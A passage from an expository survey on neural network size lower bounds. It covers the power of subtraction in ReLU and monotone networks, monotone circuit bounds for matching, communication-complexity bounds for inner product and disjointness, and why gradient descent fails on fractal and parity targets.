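For some functions, allowing subtraction reduces the number of neurons from exponential to polynomial. One example is the weight of the heaviest directed spanning tree in a graph. In such a tree, each vertex except a fixed root has one outgoing edge, and following these edges from any vertex leads to the root. Hertrich and Stargalla proved that networks without subtraction need $2^{\Omega(n)}$ neurons to compute this weight, while unrestricted networks need only $\mathcal{O}(n^3)$.

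The small network can remove the vertices one at a time. To remove vertex $k$, let $M$ be the largest weight on an edge leaving $k$, add $M$ to a running total, and update the weight of every edge between two remaining vertices $i$ and $j$:

$$c_{ij} \leftarrow \max\{c_{ij},\;\; c_{ik} + c_{kj} - M\}.$$

The second option is to go from $i$ to $j$ through $k$. Subtracting $M$ corrects the total, because $k$ then uses its edge to $j$ instead of its best edge.

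Suppose vertex 3 is the root and $c_{12} = 5$, $c_{13} = 1$, $c_{21} = 4$ and $c_{23} = 2$. Taking the best edge at each vertex gives 9, but those edges form a loop between 1 and 2. Removing vertex 1 adds $M = 5$ to the total and leaves $c_{23} = \max\{2,\, 4+1-5\} = 2$. Removing vertex 2 then adds 2, for a total of 7, which is the weight of the path $1 \to 2 \to 3$. Each removal updates at most $n^2$ weights, which gives the $\mathcal{O}(n^3)$ neurons.

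A single subtraction at the very end is enough. The identity

$$[u - v]_+ = \max\{u, v\} - v$$

moves a subtraction from inside a neuron to its output. By repeating a step of this kind, Hertrich and Loho rewrote every maxout network with $s$ neurons as $g - h$, where $g$ and $h$ are monotone networks with $s$ neurons each. The spanning-tree function is therefore the difference of two monotone networks with $\mathcal{O}(n^3)$ neurons, although no monotone network of polynomial size computes it directly.

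Circuits that add and multiply can also need to be much larger if they cannot subtract. In *Negations are powerful even in small depth*, Cavalar, Fabris and colleagues (2025) constructed a polynomial in $n$ variables that is the difference between the outputs of two small monotone circuits of depth three, but needs $2^{\Omega(n)}$ gates to compute without subtraction.

### Exact matching with subtraction

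Nobody knows whether an unrestricted ReLU network of polynomial size can compute the heaviest matching exactly, even for the assignment problem. Compiling Edmonds' algorithm into a network that works on binary digits gives only an approximation.

*Two Linear Programs are Better than One* (Black, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) showed that a large extension complexity doesn't by itself rule out a small unrestricted network. Its example is the problem of finding, on an even number of vertices, the heaviest set of edges that leaves some connected component with an odd number of vertices. The corresponding polytope also has extension complexity $2^{\Omega(n)}$, but an unrestricted network with $\mathcal{O}(n^8)$ neurons computes the largest weight exactly.

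With non-negative weights, the best such set contains every edge except those between some odd set of vertices and the rest. The network therefore has to find the cheapest odd cut, which is the smallest total weight of the edges it must leave out. For a vertex $v$, let $\lambda_1 \le \dots \le \lambda_{n-1}$ be the costs of the cheapest cuts that separate $v$ from each other vertex. Black and colleagues proved that the cheapest odd cut costs

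$$\min_v\,(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2 + \lambda_3 - \dots + \lambda_{n-1}).$$

In the four-vertex example, the cut that isolates vertex 4 has weight $1 + 3 + 2 = 6$. The minimum cuts between vertex 4 and each of the other three vertices all have weight 6, so their alternating sum is $6 - 6 + 6 = 6$. The formula gives 9, 9 and 6 for vertices 1, 2 and 3, so the minimum over all four vertices is 6. The edges have total weight 17, so the answer is $17 - 6 = 11$. Networks of size $\mathcal{O}(n^6)$ can compute the weight of each minimum cut between a pair of vertices, and sorting networks can sort these weights.

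Black and colleagues also found functions that need exponentially many neurons for exact computation even with subtraction. These functions come from matroids. A matroid is a rule for which sets of $n$ items are allowed, under which repeatedly adding the heaviest item that keeps the set allowed always produces the heaviest allowed set. For nearly every matroid, a network that computes the weight of the heaviest allowed set needs $2^{\Omega(n)}$ neurons. The proof is a counting argument, and nearly all matroids are too irregular for a short program to decide which sets are allowed, so these functions, like the coin-toss functions, aren't examples with a fast algorithm. Hertrich and Stargalla name matching in general graphs as a candidate for a function that has a fast algorithm but no polynomial-size exact network.

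### Monotone circuits

The Boolean counterpart is to decide whether a bipartite graph with $n$ vertices on each side has a perfect matching. The input has one bit for each of the $n^2$ possible edges. Adding an edge never destroys a perfect matching, so a monotone circuit, which has AND and OR gates but no NOT gates, can compute the answer. Circuits with NOT gates need only polynomial size.

Razborov proved in 1985 that monotone circuits for matching need $n^{\Omega(\log n)}$ gates. This remained the best lower bound for 40 years, until *Monotone Circuit Complexity of Matching* (Cavalar, Göös and colleagues, 2025) proved an exponential one, $2^{n^{1/3-o(1)}}$. *Monotone circuit lower bounds from spread matchings* (Rao, August 2026) raised it to $2^{\Omega(\sqrt n)}$. The best upper bound reported in *Truly Supercritical Trade-offs for Resolution, Cutting Planes, Monotone Circuits, and Weisfeiler-Leman*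 (2024) is $2^{\mathcal{O}(n)}$.

The proof by Cavalar and colleagues tests the circuit on two kinds of random graph. One is a random perfect matching. The other is built by colouring an odd number of vertices white and the rest black, then joining every two vertices of the same colour on opposite sides of the bipartite graph. This graph has no perfect matching, because an odd number of white vertices can't pair up among themselves. The proof approximates each gate in turn by a test for whether the graph contains any matching from a short list of small matchings. When a list gets too long, many of its matchings share a common core and are otherwise spread out, so the proof replaces them with the core, which introduces little error. At the output, a short list can't distinguish the two kinds of graph, because a random perfect matching contains a given edge with probability only $1/n$ and so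 rarely contains any matching on the list.

Rao's theorem also covers approximation. As Andrades (2026) states it in *Circuit complexity of CLIQUE with a logarithmic negation budget*, a monotone circuit needs $2^{\Omega(q/\sqrt r)}$ gates to distinguish bipartite graphs with a matching of size $r$ from those with no matching of size $q < r$. Setting $q = r/2$ gives a bound of $2^{\Omega(\sqrt r)}$, so monotone circuits need exponential size even to estimate the size of the largest matching to within a factor of 2.

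A few NOT gates are enough to remove this hardness. Michael Fischer proved that any circuit on $N$ input bits can be rebuilt with at most $\lceil\log_2(N+1)\rceil$ NOT gates and only polynomially more gates in total. For matching with 100 vertices on each side, this bound is 14 NOT gates.

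## How many neurons are needed at any depth: disjointness and inner product

If a network may have any number of layers, the best known lower bounds on its size for polynomial-time benign functions are only about linear in the number of inputs. Vardi and colleagues proved such bounds using communication complexity, the number of bits two people must exchange to evaluate a function when each knows only part of the input. A small network for inner product mod 2 or disjointness would let the two people evaluate that function by exchanging few bits, but both functions require many.

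### Two players with half the input each

Alice knows a vector $\mathbf{x}$ of $d$ bits, Bob knows $\mathbf{y}$, and they want the value of some function $f(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})$. They agree beforehand on a protocol, which determines who speaks when and what each bit means. Only the bits they exchange count, however much each of them computes. Alice can always send her whole vector and let Bob reply with the answer, which takes $d+1$ bits. They may also toss coins that both see, and the protocol then has to be right with probability at least $\tfrac23$ on every input.

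Random coins sometimes greatly reduce the communication needed. To test whether $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{y}$, the players pick a random set of positions and compare the parities of their bits there. The parities always match if the vectors are equal, and differ with probability $1/2$ otherwise. Ten such tests use 20 bits and detect a difference with probability above 99.9%, however large $d$ is.

For inner product mod 2, coins save almost nothing. Some outcome of the coins makes the protocol right on at least $\tfrac23$ of the $4^d$ inputs, so fix that outcome. What Alice says depends only on her row of the table and on the conversation so far, and what Bob says only on his column and the conversation. A protocol with $c$ bits therefore cuts the table into at most $2^c$ rectangles $A_i \times B_i$ and gives one answer on each. In the table of signs for $\mathrm{IP}_d$, the pluses and minuses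 in a rectangle differ in number by at most $\sqrt{|A_i||B_i|2^d}$. Right answers outnumber wrong ones by at least $4^d/3$, so

$$\frac{4^d}{3} \;\le\; \sum_i \sqrt{|A_i||B_i|\,2^d} \;\le\; \sqrt{2^c \cdot 4^d \cdot 2^d}.$$

The last step combines the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality with the fact that the rectangles have $4^d$ entries in total, which gives $c \ge d - 3.2$. For $d = 100$ the players need at least 97 bits, and the obvious protocol uses 101.

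Bala Kalyanasundaram and Georg Schnitger proved that disjointness also needs order $d$ bits, but the proof is harder. Two random vectors are disjoint with probability only $(3/4)^d$, so on random inputs the players can answer "not disjoint" without communicating and almost never be wrong. In a later proof, Razborov used vectors with about $d/4$ ones each that are either disjoint or have a single 1 in common.

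### A network becomes a conversation

Suppose both players know a network that computes $f$. In 1993, Noam Nisan showed how they can evaluate a threshold gate with little communication. The gate compares the weighted sum of Alice's bits, which she knows, with a number that Bob knows. Any threshold gate on $m$ bits can be rewritten with integer weights of order $m \log m$ binary digits, so both numbers are integers of about that length. The highest digit where they differ decides which is larger. The players find that digit by binary search, using random parities to test blocks of digits for equality. With 200 inputs, the numbers have about 1,500 digits and the search takes 11 steps. Nisan's protocol uses $\mathcal{O}(\log m + \log(1/\delta))$ bits of communication if it may fail with probability $\delta$.

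A ReLU neuron is harder to handle because its output is a real number that might take many bits to send. Vardi and colleagues noticed that the players only need to find out whether each neuron is active, meaning that its weighted sum is positive. An inactive neuron outputs 0, and an active one outputs its weighted sum. So once the players know which neurons in the earlier layers are active, the next neuron's weighted sum reduces to a weighted sum of the input bits, and they can test its sign with Nisan's protocol.

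The network for $\mathrm{IP}_2$ computes $z_1 = [x_1+y_1-1]_+$ and $z_2 = [x_2+y_2-1]_+$ in its first hidden layer, and $[z_1+z_2]_+$ and $[z_1+z_2-1]_+$ in its second. It outputs $[z_1+z_2]_+ - 2[z_1+z_2-1]_+$. Let all four input bits be 1.

| Neuron | Its sum, in terms of the input bits | Alice's part | Bob's part | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | $x_1+y_1-1$ | 1 | 0 | yes |
| $z_2$ | $x_2+y_2-1$ | 1 | 0 | yes |
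| $[z_1+z_2]_+$ | $x_1+x_2+y_1+y_2-2$ | 2 | 0 | yes |
| $[z_1+z_2-1]_+$ | $x_1+x_2+y_1+y_2-3$ | 2 | $-1$ | yes |
| output | $4-x_1-x_2-y_1-y_2$ | $-2$ | 2 | no |

The output isn't positive, so the answer is 0, which is correct for two shared 1s. If $y_2$ had been 0, the second neuron would have been inactive, and $x_2$ and $y_2$ would have dropped out of all the later sums.

For a network with $s$ neurons, where $s$ is at most of order $d$, the players let each test fail with probability at most of order $1/d^2$. The chance that any test fails is then of order $1/d$, and the whole conversation takes $\mathcal{O}(s\log d)$ bits. Since $\mathrm{IP}_d$ and $\mathrm{DISJ}_d$ need order $d$ bits, $s$ must be at least of order $d/\log d$. The argument doesn't depend on the network's depth, width or weight sizes. It also covers any activation with $k$ linear pieces, because a binary search finds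 the right piece with about $\log k$ threshold tests. The bound then becomes $d/(\log d \cdot \log k)$.

### Networks that are right on average

For inner product the bound survives in $L_2$. Suppose a network $N$ approximates $\mathrm{IP}_d$ with an $L_2$ error of $\tfrac1{20}$ on uniformly random bits. Then

$$[3N-1]_+ - [3N-2]_+$$

is exactly right wherever $N$ is within $\tfrac13$ of the true value, which is the case on all but $9/400$, or 2.25%, of the inputs. To handle every input, Vardi and colleagues use the identity that gives one value of $\mathrm{IP}_d$ from four random ones. Both players see the random vectors, so they can compute one of the four values without speaking. The other three cost $\mathcal{O}(s \log d)$ bits, and the chance of a wrong answer is about 9% at most.

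The rectangle count allows a larger error because it already concerns the average over all inputs. A network with an $L_2$ error of $\tfrac13$ is on the correct side of $\tfrac12$ for at least $\tfrac59$ of the inputs. Beating random guessing by that much requires order $d$ bits of communication, and hence order $d/\log d$ neurons.

On uniformly random bits, the constant 0 approximates disjointness with a root mean squared error of $(3/4)^{d/2}$, which is about 0.0000006 for $d = 100$. So an $L_2$ bound for disjointness has to use a different distribution, such as Razborov's.

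### Exact computation and the missing logarithm

The factor $\log d$ comes from the communication needed to compare two numbers. In Jan Krajíček's model of real communication, each comparison takes one round. Alice and Bob each send a real number to a referee, who announces whether Alice's is larger. A network with $s$ neurons, including the output neuron, then gives a protocol with $s$ rounds and no chance of error.

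Even with such a referee, inner product needs at least $d/2$ rounds. The proof tracks a set $A$ of rows and a set $B$ of columns such that each of the referee's announcements so far has been the same for every pair in $A \times B$. Let $a$ be the median of the numbers Alice would send next for the rows in $A$, and $b$ the median of Bob's numbers for the columns in $B$. If $a > b$, we keep the half of the rows where Alice's number is at least $a$ and the half of the columns where Bob's is at most $b$, so Alice's number is larger for every remaining pair. If $a \le b$, we keep the half of the rows where Alice's number is at most $a$ and the half of the columns where Bob's is at least $b$, so Alice's number is never larger.

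After $s$ rounds at least $2^{d-s}$ rows and $2^{d-s}$ columns remain, and the function has a single value on all of them. By the bound on rectangles, a part of the $\mathrm{IP}_d$ table with a single value satisfies $|A||B| \le \sqrt{|A||B|2^d}$, so it has at most $2^d$ entries. Hence $4^{d-s} \le 2^d$, which gives

$$s \ge \frac{d}{2}.$$

This argument uses only the fact that the network's output is on the correct side of some threshold, so it also applies to every network whose output is within $\tfrac13$ of $\mathrm{IP}_d$ on all inputs.

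Halving doesn't work for disjointness, because the pairs that share a 1 in the first position form a rectangle that covers a quarter of the table, and the function is 0 on all of it. A proof has to use the disjoint pairs instead. There are $3^d$ of them, but a rectangle that contains only disjoint pairs has at most $2^d$ entries. For $d = 10$, there are 59,049 disjoint pairs, and such a rectangle contains at most 1,024 of them. Vardi and colleagues take the lower bound of order $d$ rounds from earlier work by Chattopadhyay, Lovett and Vinyals, which uses a comparison of this kind. Linear bounds for inner product on threshold circuits have been known since 1993. The linear bound for disjointness on these circuits was new, and so were both bounds for ReLU networks.

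### Networks that match the bounds

Disjointness takes $d+2$ neurons. With $z_i = [x_i+y_i-1]_+$,

$$\mathrm{DISJ}_d(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) = [1 - z_1 - \dots - z_d]_+ .$$

If the vectors share no 1, the sum of the $z_i$ is 0 and the result is 1. If they share at least one 1, the result is 0.

So disjointness needs many neurons but few layers. The formula has depth 3, and depth 2 is enough if the output neuron may apply a threshold, because it only has to test whether $1 - z_1 - \dots - z_d$ is positive. With an ordinary output neuron, depth-2 networks with polynomial weights need $2^{\Omega(\sqrt d)}$ neurons to stay within $\tfrac13$ of $\mathrm{DISJ}_d$ at every input. This follows from a theorem about quantum communication that Razborov proved in 2003.

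The depth-3 network for inner product has $2d+1$ neurons, and half of them compute the parity of the number of shared 1s. With more layers, parity takes far fewer neurons. If $2^k > d$, the sawtooth $\varphi^k$ from the digit extractor gives the parity of a whole number $s \le d$ as $\varphi^k(s/2^k)$, using $2k$ neurons. For $d = 1{,}000$, ten applications of $\varphi$ are enough, so inner product takes $1{,}000 + 20 + 1 = 1{,}021$ neurons, compared with the lower bound of 500.

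The parity of 1,000 single bits takes only 21 neurons by the same method. A function that depends on all its inputs therefore doesn't necessarily need a linear number of neurons, since a single neuron can take them all as input. Inner product needs many neurons because each of Alice's $d$ bits has to be combined separately with the corresponding bit of Bob's.

### From bits to the cube

These bounds concern functions of bits, while a benign function takes real inputs. Vardi and colleagues' Proposition 6.1 connects the two. For a function $g$ from $\{0,1\}^d$ to $\{0,1\}$, it adds up the bumps from the counting argument for smooth functions, made four times as high. If $A_\mathbf{z}$ is the small cube of side $\tfrac14$ at the corner $\mathbf{z}$, the extension of $g$ to $[0,1]^d$ is

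$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{\mathbf{z}\in\{0,1\}^d} g(\mathbf{z})\,\max\{0,\; 1 - 4\,\mathrm{dist}(\mathbf{x}, A_\mathbf{z})\}.$$

In one dimension with $g(0) = 0$ and $g(1) = 1$, this $f$ is 0 up to $\tfrac12$, rises with slope 4, and equals 1 from $\tfrac34$ on. The bumps don't overlap, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 4 in every dimension. The sum has $2^d$ terms, but an algorithm can evaluate it by rounding $\mathbf{x}$ to the nearest corner and computing only that corner's term.

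The input distribution is uniform on the small cubes, so each coordinate has density at most 2. As in the depth-2 bound for inner product, fixing a suitable position within the small cubes turns a network that approximates $f$ into one of the same size that approximates $g$ at least as well. So if $g$ is hard to approximate with networks of some size, $f$ is too.

In the other direction, two neurons per coordinate round an input from the small cubes to a bit:

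$$[2x_i - \tfrac12]_+ - [2x_i - \tfrac32]_+ .$$

A network of size $m$ for $g$ thus becomes one of size $m + 2d$ that equals $f$ on all the small cubes.

The proposition gives a size separation for inner product. Networks with $\mathcal{O}(d)$ neurons approximate the extended function with zero $L_2$ error, but networks with $o(d/\log d)$ neurons cannot reduce the $L_2$ error to $\tfrac1{20}$.

In $L_\infty$ the rounding network is no use, because it differs from $f$ between the small cubes. Vardi and colleagues instead take as their target whatever the small network for disjointness or inner product computes on the whole cube. For disjointness this is

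$$\Big[1 - \sum_{i=1}^d [x_i+y_i-1]_+\Big]_+ ,$$

now with real $x_i$ and $y_i$. Its Lipschitz constant is at most $\sqrt{2d}$, so it is polynomial-time benign. A network with $\mathcal{O}(d)$ neurons equals this target everywhere by construction. Any network within $\tfrac13$ of it everywhere would decide disjointness at the corners, so it needs at least order $d$ neurons.

### One more logarithm at high accuracy

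Both separations hold at a fixed accuracy. If the required accuracy improves with $d$, counting linear pieces gives a slightly larger bound for a very simple function,

$$Q(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{x_1^2 + \dots + x_d^2}{d}.$$

A ReLU network with $s$ hidden neurons has at most $2^s$ patterns of active neurons. The inputs with a given pattern form a convex set, and the network is affine on that set. Let $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{q}$ be two points in one such set. At their midpoint, the network's value is the average of its values at $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{q}$, but the value of $Q$ is less than the average of $Q(\mathbf{p})$ and $Q(\mathbf{q})$ by $\|\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{q}\|^2/(4d)$. If the network is within $\epsilon$ of $Q$ everywhere, then $\|\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{q}\|^2 \le 8d\epsilon$.

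A set of this diameter has at most the volume of a ball of the same diameter, which is at most $(34.2\,\epsilon)^{d/2}$. The sets have to fill a cube of volume 1, so there are at least $(34.2\,\epsilon)^{-d/2}$ of them. For $\epsilon = 1/d^2$ this gives

$$s \ge d\,(\log_2 d - 2.6),$$

or about 7,400 neurons for $d = 1{,}000$. The order is right, because a combination of sawtooths,

$$x - \frac{\varphi(x)}{4} - \frac{\varphi^2(x)}{4^2} - \dots - \frac{\varphi^m(x)}{4^m},$$

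is within $4^{-(m+1)}$ of $x^2$, and $m$ only has to be about $\log_2 d$. The whole sum takes $\mathcal{O}(d\log d)$ neurons. A similar estimate of the average error on each piece gives the same order in $L_2$ for uniform inputs, at accuracy $d^{-4}$.

### The barrier at $d \log^2 d$

Much larger lower bounds would again solve a problem in circuit complexity. Vardi and colleagues proved that if networks with $\mathcal{O}(d\log^2 d)$ neurons cannot approximate some polynomial-time benign function to some accuracy $1/\text{poly}(d)$ in $L_2$ under a distribution with polynomially bounded marginal density, then some function in $\mathsf{P}$ has no linear-size threshold circuits.

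One logarithm comes from the number of input bits and the other from the number of output bits. Suppose every function in $\mathsf{P}$ had threshold circuits of linear size. The algorithm for a benign function reads $\mathcal{O}(d\log d)$ bits, so each bit of its output would take $\mathcal{O}(d\log d)$ gates. There are $\mathcal{O}(\log d)$ output bits, so the circuit would have $\mathcal{O}(d\log^2 d)$ gates. The deep digit extractor also takes $\mathcal{O}(d\log^2 d)$ neurons, so the whole compiled network would have $\mathcal{O}(d\log^2 d)$ neurons.

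The requirement that the Lipschitz constant be polynomial in $d$ matters here too. The sawtooth $\varphi^k(x_1)$ with $k = d\log^3 d$ needs at least $k-1$ hidden neurons at any depth, which is more than order $d\log^2 d$, but its slopes have magnitude $2^k$, so it doesn't meet this requirement.

There is neither a proved lower bound nor a barrier of this kind between $d\log d$ and $d\log^2 d$. This gap exists only for functions of real inputs. If a function takes bits and returns a bit, a threshold circuit with $s$ gates gives a network with $2s+1$ neurons, so proving that such a function needs more than linearly many neurons would already be a new result about threshold circuits.

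The theorem doesn't cover $L_\infty$, because the compiled network is wrong on the slivers where the digit extractor fails. Taking the median of $2d+1$ copies of the network fixes this but raises the size to about $d^2\log^2 d$. An $L_\infty$ lower bound beyond that size would again imply that some function in $\mathsf{P}$ has no linear-size threshold circuits. A proof of a smaller $L_\infty$ lower bound could exploit the slivers, but nobody has found one that gets much past $d \log d$.

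### Element distinctness

When Vardi and colleagues wrote, nobody could rule out that every function in $\mathsf{P}$ has linear-size circuits, even with only two inputs per gate. The best lower bound for an explicit function of $n$ bits was about $3.1n$ gates, and *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* mentions a recent improvement to $3.5n$. OpenAI's paper *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths*, posted on 24 November 2026, settled the question for two-input gates but didn't advertise the result. According to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed it while reading the proof.

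This is the earlier bound for element distinctness. For $2^w$ words of $2w$ bits each, $n$ bits in total, a circuit needs at least order $n(\log n)^\eta$ gates for some $\eta > 0$. Sorting the list and comparing neighbours takes order $n\log n$ gates, so $\eta$ is at most 1.

The proof depends on each gate having few inputs. It bounds the size of networks in which each vertex joins at most three wires. Go Check Yourself proved in Lean that a circuit with $s$ two-input gates can be converted into such a network with at most $n + 3s + 2$ vertices. A threshold gate that takes all $n$ bits as input can't be replaced by a fixed number of these vertices.

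A lower bound on the number of two-input gates does carry over to the number of wires in a threshold circuit whose weights are all $1$ or $-1$. Order $m$ two-input gates can add $m$ bits, so a threshold circuit with $W$ wires can be converted into a circuit with order $W$ two-input gates. Element distinctness therefore needs order $n(\log n)^\eta$ wires in such threshold circuits, whatever their depth. But $s$ gates can have up to $s(n+s)$ wires, so this implies only a lower bound of order $(\log n)^\eta$ on the number of gates.

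For ReLU networks, element distinctness cannot give a superlinear bound at all. A weighted sum turns each word into a whole number without using any neurons. A sorting network due to Ajtai, Komlós and Szemerédi sorts $2^w$ numbers with order $w2^w$ comparisons, which is order $n$, and each comparison takes a constant number of neurons. If $a_1 \le a_2 \le \dots$ are the sorted numbers, then

$$\Big[1 - \sum_i\, [1 - (a_{i+1} - a_i)]_+\Big]_+$$

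is 1 if they all differ and 0 otherwise. The network has $\mathcal{O}(n)$ neurons in total.

In *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, Zhou (2026) credits the circuit bound to Weis and extends it to certain encodings of the satisfiability problem, again only for two-input gates. It is still unknown whether some function in $\mathsf{P}$ needs more than linearly many threshold gates, so the barrier at $d\log^2 d$ remains.

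### Sigmoid neurons can multiply

The linear lower bound for inner product holds for ReLU neurons and threshold gates, but not for sigmoid neurons. In November 2026, *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* proved that $\mathcal{O}(\sqrt{d\log d})$ sigmoid neurons are enough to compute $\mathrm{IP}_d$. The network's depth grows with $d$, its weights are unrestricted, and its outputs for 0 and 1 may be arbitrarily close together. ReLU networks need $d/2$ neurons even under these conditions.

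Multiplication explains how a saving of this size is possible. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ is curved, so for a suitable constant $a$ and a small $\delta$,

$$\frac{\sigma(a+\delta t) + \sigma(a-\delta t) - 2\sigma(a)}{\delta^2\,\sigma''(a)}$$

is as close to $t^2$ as we like. The product $uv$ is a quarter of $(u+v)^2 - (u-v)^2$, so a few sigmoid neurons multiply two numbers to any accuracy.

A single product can contain a whole inner product. Let $\mathbf{x} = (1,1,1)$ and $\mathbf{y} = (1,0,1)$. Alice's bits, with the first as the last digit, form the number 111, and Bob's bits in the opposite order form 101. Their product is

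$$111 \times 101 = 11211,$$

and its middle digit, 2, is the number of shared 1s. The middle digit collects exactly the products $x_iy_i$ of bits in matching positions.

To read the middle digit, the network has to remove all the digits above it one at a time, which takes many neurons when the number is long. It needs fewer if it cuts the vectors into blocks of length $\ell$, multiplies block by block, and adds up the products, so that it has to read only one middle digit. In a base larger than $d$, each digit takes about $\log_2 d$ bits. The number of neurons is then of order $d/\ell$ for the multiplications and $\ell\log d$ for reading the digit, and $\ell = \sqrt{d/\log d}$ balances the two at $\sqrt{d\log d}$. For $d = 10{,}000$, blocks of length 27 require 371 multiplications and the removal of about 378 bits, whereas a ReLU network needs at least 5,000 neurons.

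Alice and Bob cannot use the protocol for ReLU networks on such a computation. The protocol relies on every weighted sum splitting into Alice's part plus Bob's part once they know which ReLU neurons are active, but a product of her number and his doesn't split this way. The numbers in the example have about 750 binary digits, and the weights that produce accurate squares need even more, so using fewer neurons requires extreme precision.

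Passing real numbers between neurons can also help ReLU networks. The selection function takes $n$ bits and an address, and returns the bit at that address. Pascal Koiran showed in the 1990s that order $\sqrt n$ neurons are enough to compute it, with either ReLU or sigmoid activations, while threshold circuits need order $n/\log n$ gates. For sigmoid networks with unrestricted weights and depth, the best known lower bound for any explicit function is order $n^{1/4}$, and that bound is also for selection. It isn't clear whether polynomial-size ordinary circuits can simulate all such networks of polynomial size.

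## What hardness of approximation implies for training

A small network for a function is useful only if someone can find its weights. People usually use gradient descent, which starts from random weights and measures the loss, the network's average error. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and each step uses it to move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If the gradient is almost zero at the start, the weights hardly move. This happens for several of the functions that deep networks can approximate with far fewer neurons than shallow networks need.

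### Flat gradients on a fractal

*Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) studies yes-or-no labels based on fractals. In the simplest case, the fractal starts as the interval from 0 to 1, and each of $n$ steps removes the middle third of every remaining piece, leaving $2^n$ intervals of length $3^{-n}$. Positive examples come from these intervals and negative examples from the removed thirds. A network of depth $2n+1$ and width 10 can label every example correctly by folding copies of the fractal onto each other, while a depth-2 network needs at least $2^{n-1}$ neurons.

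The accuracy a shallow network can reach depends on where the negative examples lie. If most of them come from the first few rounds of removal, a shallow network can label most examples correctly. If they all come from the last round, it can barely beat guessing, and gradient descent fails on deep networks too. The intervals left after many rounds have almost no total length, so the neurons of a randomly initialized network are unlikely to bend inside any of them. The network is then a straight line on each interval, and because the positive and negative examples there are equally numerous and have the same centre, their contributions to the gradient cancel.

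For $n = 50$, a network of depth 101 and width 100 is more than large enough to represent the labels. But with the starting weights that Malach and Shalev-Shwartz assume, its gradient is exactly zero with probability at least 99%.

They also trained networks on two-dimensional fractals with five rounds of removal, using 50,000 examples and a million steps of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. On a two-dimensional Cantor set with negative examples spread evenly over the rounds, the best test accuracy rose from 74% with one hidden layer to 99% with five. The table shows how the best accuracy with five hidden layers changes as the negative examples move to later rounds.

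| Fractal | Copies per round | Negatives spread evenly | Negatives mostly in late rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D Cantor set | 4 | 99% | 78% |
| Pentaflake | 5 | 90% | 56% |
| Vicsek | 5 | 86% | 59% |
| Sierpinski triangle | 3 | 98% | 98% |

The Sierpinski triangle may be an exception because it has only $3^5 = 243$ pieces, compared with 1,024 or 3,125 for the others.

### When depth-3 networks cannot beat guessing

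Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that gradient-based training always fails when shallow networks can barely beat guessing. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) proved a version of this in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*. They measure a network $N$'s error on labels $f(\mathbf{x}) = \pm1$ with the hinge loss, the average of $\max\{0, 1 - f(\mathbf{x})N(\mathbf{x})\}$. A network that always outputs 0 has loss 1. If $N$ stays between $-1$ and $1$, its loss is $1 - \mathbb{E}[fN]$, so it beats guessing exactly when it is positively correlated with the labels.

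The theorem concerns a sequence of bounded targets $f_n$ on $[0,1]^d$, with $d$ fixed and uniformly random inputs. It has two main conditions:

- For some $\alpha(n)$ that grows faster than every polynomial, no depth-3 ReLU network of width at most $2d\,\alpha(n)^d$ has loss below $1 - 1/\alpha(n)$.
- The trained network has $p(n)$ weights, where $p$ is a polynomial. Near its starting weights, its output has Lipschitz constant at most $L$ as a function of the weights. The derivative of the output with respect to any single weight is at most $L$ and has Lipschitz constant at most $L$ as a function of $\mathbf{x}$.

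If the targets are at most $C$ in absolute value, then $T+1$ steps of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ lower the loss by at most

$$\frac{21\,L^2C^2\max\{1,\eta^2\}\sqrt{d\,p(n)}}{\alpha(n)}\,T^2 .$$

With polynomial $L$, $\eta$ and $T$, this is smaller than one over any polynomial. The trained network may have any depth.

To prove this, let $u(\mathbf{x})$ be the derivative of the output with respect to one weight. The gradient for that weight depends on the target only through the correlation $\mathbb{E}[fu]$. Since $u$ varies slowly, a depth-3 network of the stated width can approximate it. If $u$ were noticeably correlated with $f$, that depth-3 network would predict $f$ better than guessing, which the first condition rules out. The weights therefore barely move and stay in the region where the same argument applies to the next step.

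For Telgarsky's sawtooth, one can bound the correlation directly. Let the label alternate between $+1$ and $-1$ on successive intervals of length $2^{-n}$ in the first coordinate. Between two neighbouring intervals $u$ changes by at most $L/2^n$, so their contributions nearly cancel, and

$$|\mathbb{E}[fu]| \le \frac{L}{2^{n+1}} .$$

For $n = 50$ and $L = 100$ this is about $4 \times 10^{-14}$.

The first condition is very demanding, because depth-3 networks that wide can approximate any function that isn't extremely steep. Malach and colleagues point out that the target must therefore have an exponentially large Lipschitz constant, so the theorem doesn't apply to benign functions. It also doesn't cover the targets of Eldan and Shamir or of Daniely, which depth-2 networks seem able to approximate slightly better than guessing. The proof requires smooth activations and the exact gradient,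 averaged over all inputs.

### Parities: small networks without a usable gradient

Gradient descent can also fail on functions that aren't steep. Let the target be the parity of an unknown subset $S$ of $n$ bits, written as a sign,

$$\chi_S(\mathbf{x}) = (-1)^{\sum_{i\in S} x_i} .$$

A depth-2 network needs only about $|S|$ neurons to compute the parity of the input bits in a set $S$. But *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proved that the gradient is almost the same for every $S$.

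Suppose a network $N$ has weights $w_j$ and the loss is $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}(N - \chi_S)^2$. If $g_j(\mathbf{x})$ is the derivative of the output with respect to $w_j$, the gradient for that weight is

$$\mathbb{E}[N g_j] - \mathbb{E}[\chi_S\, g_j] .$$

Only the second term depends on $S$. The $2^n$ parities are uncorrelated with one another and have average square 1, so their squared correlations with $g_j$ add up to $\mathbb{E}[g_j^2]$. Averaging over all subsets and adding up the weights gives

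$$\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_S\sum_j \mathbb{E}[\chi_S\, g_j]^2 = \frac{G^2}{2^n}, \qquad G^2 = \sum_j \mathbb{E}[g_j^2] .$$

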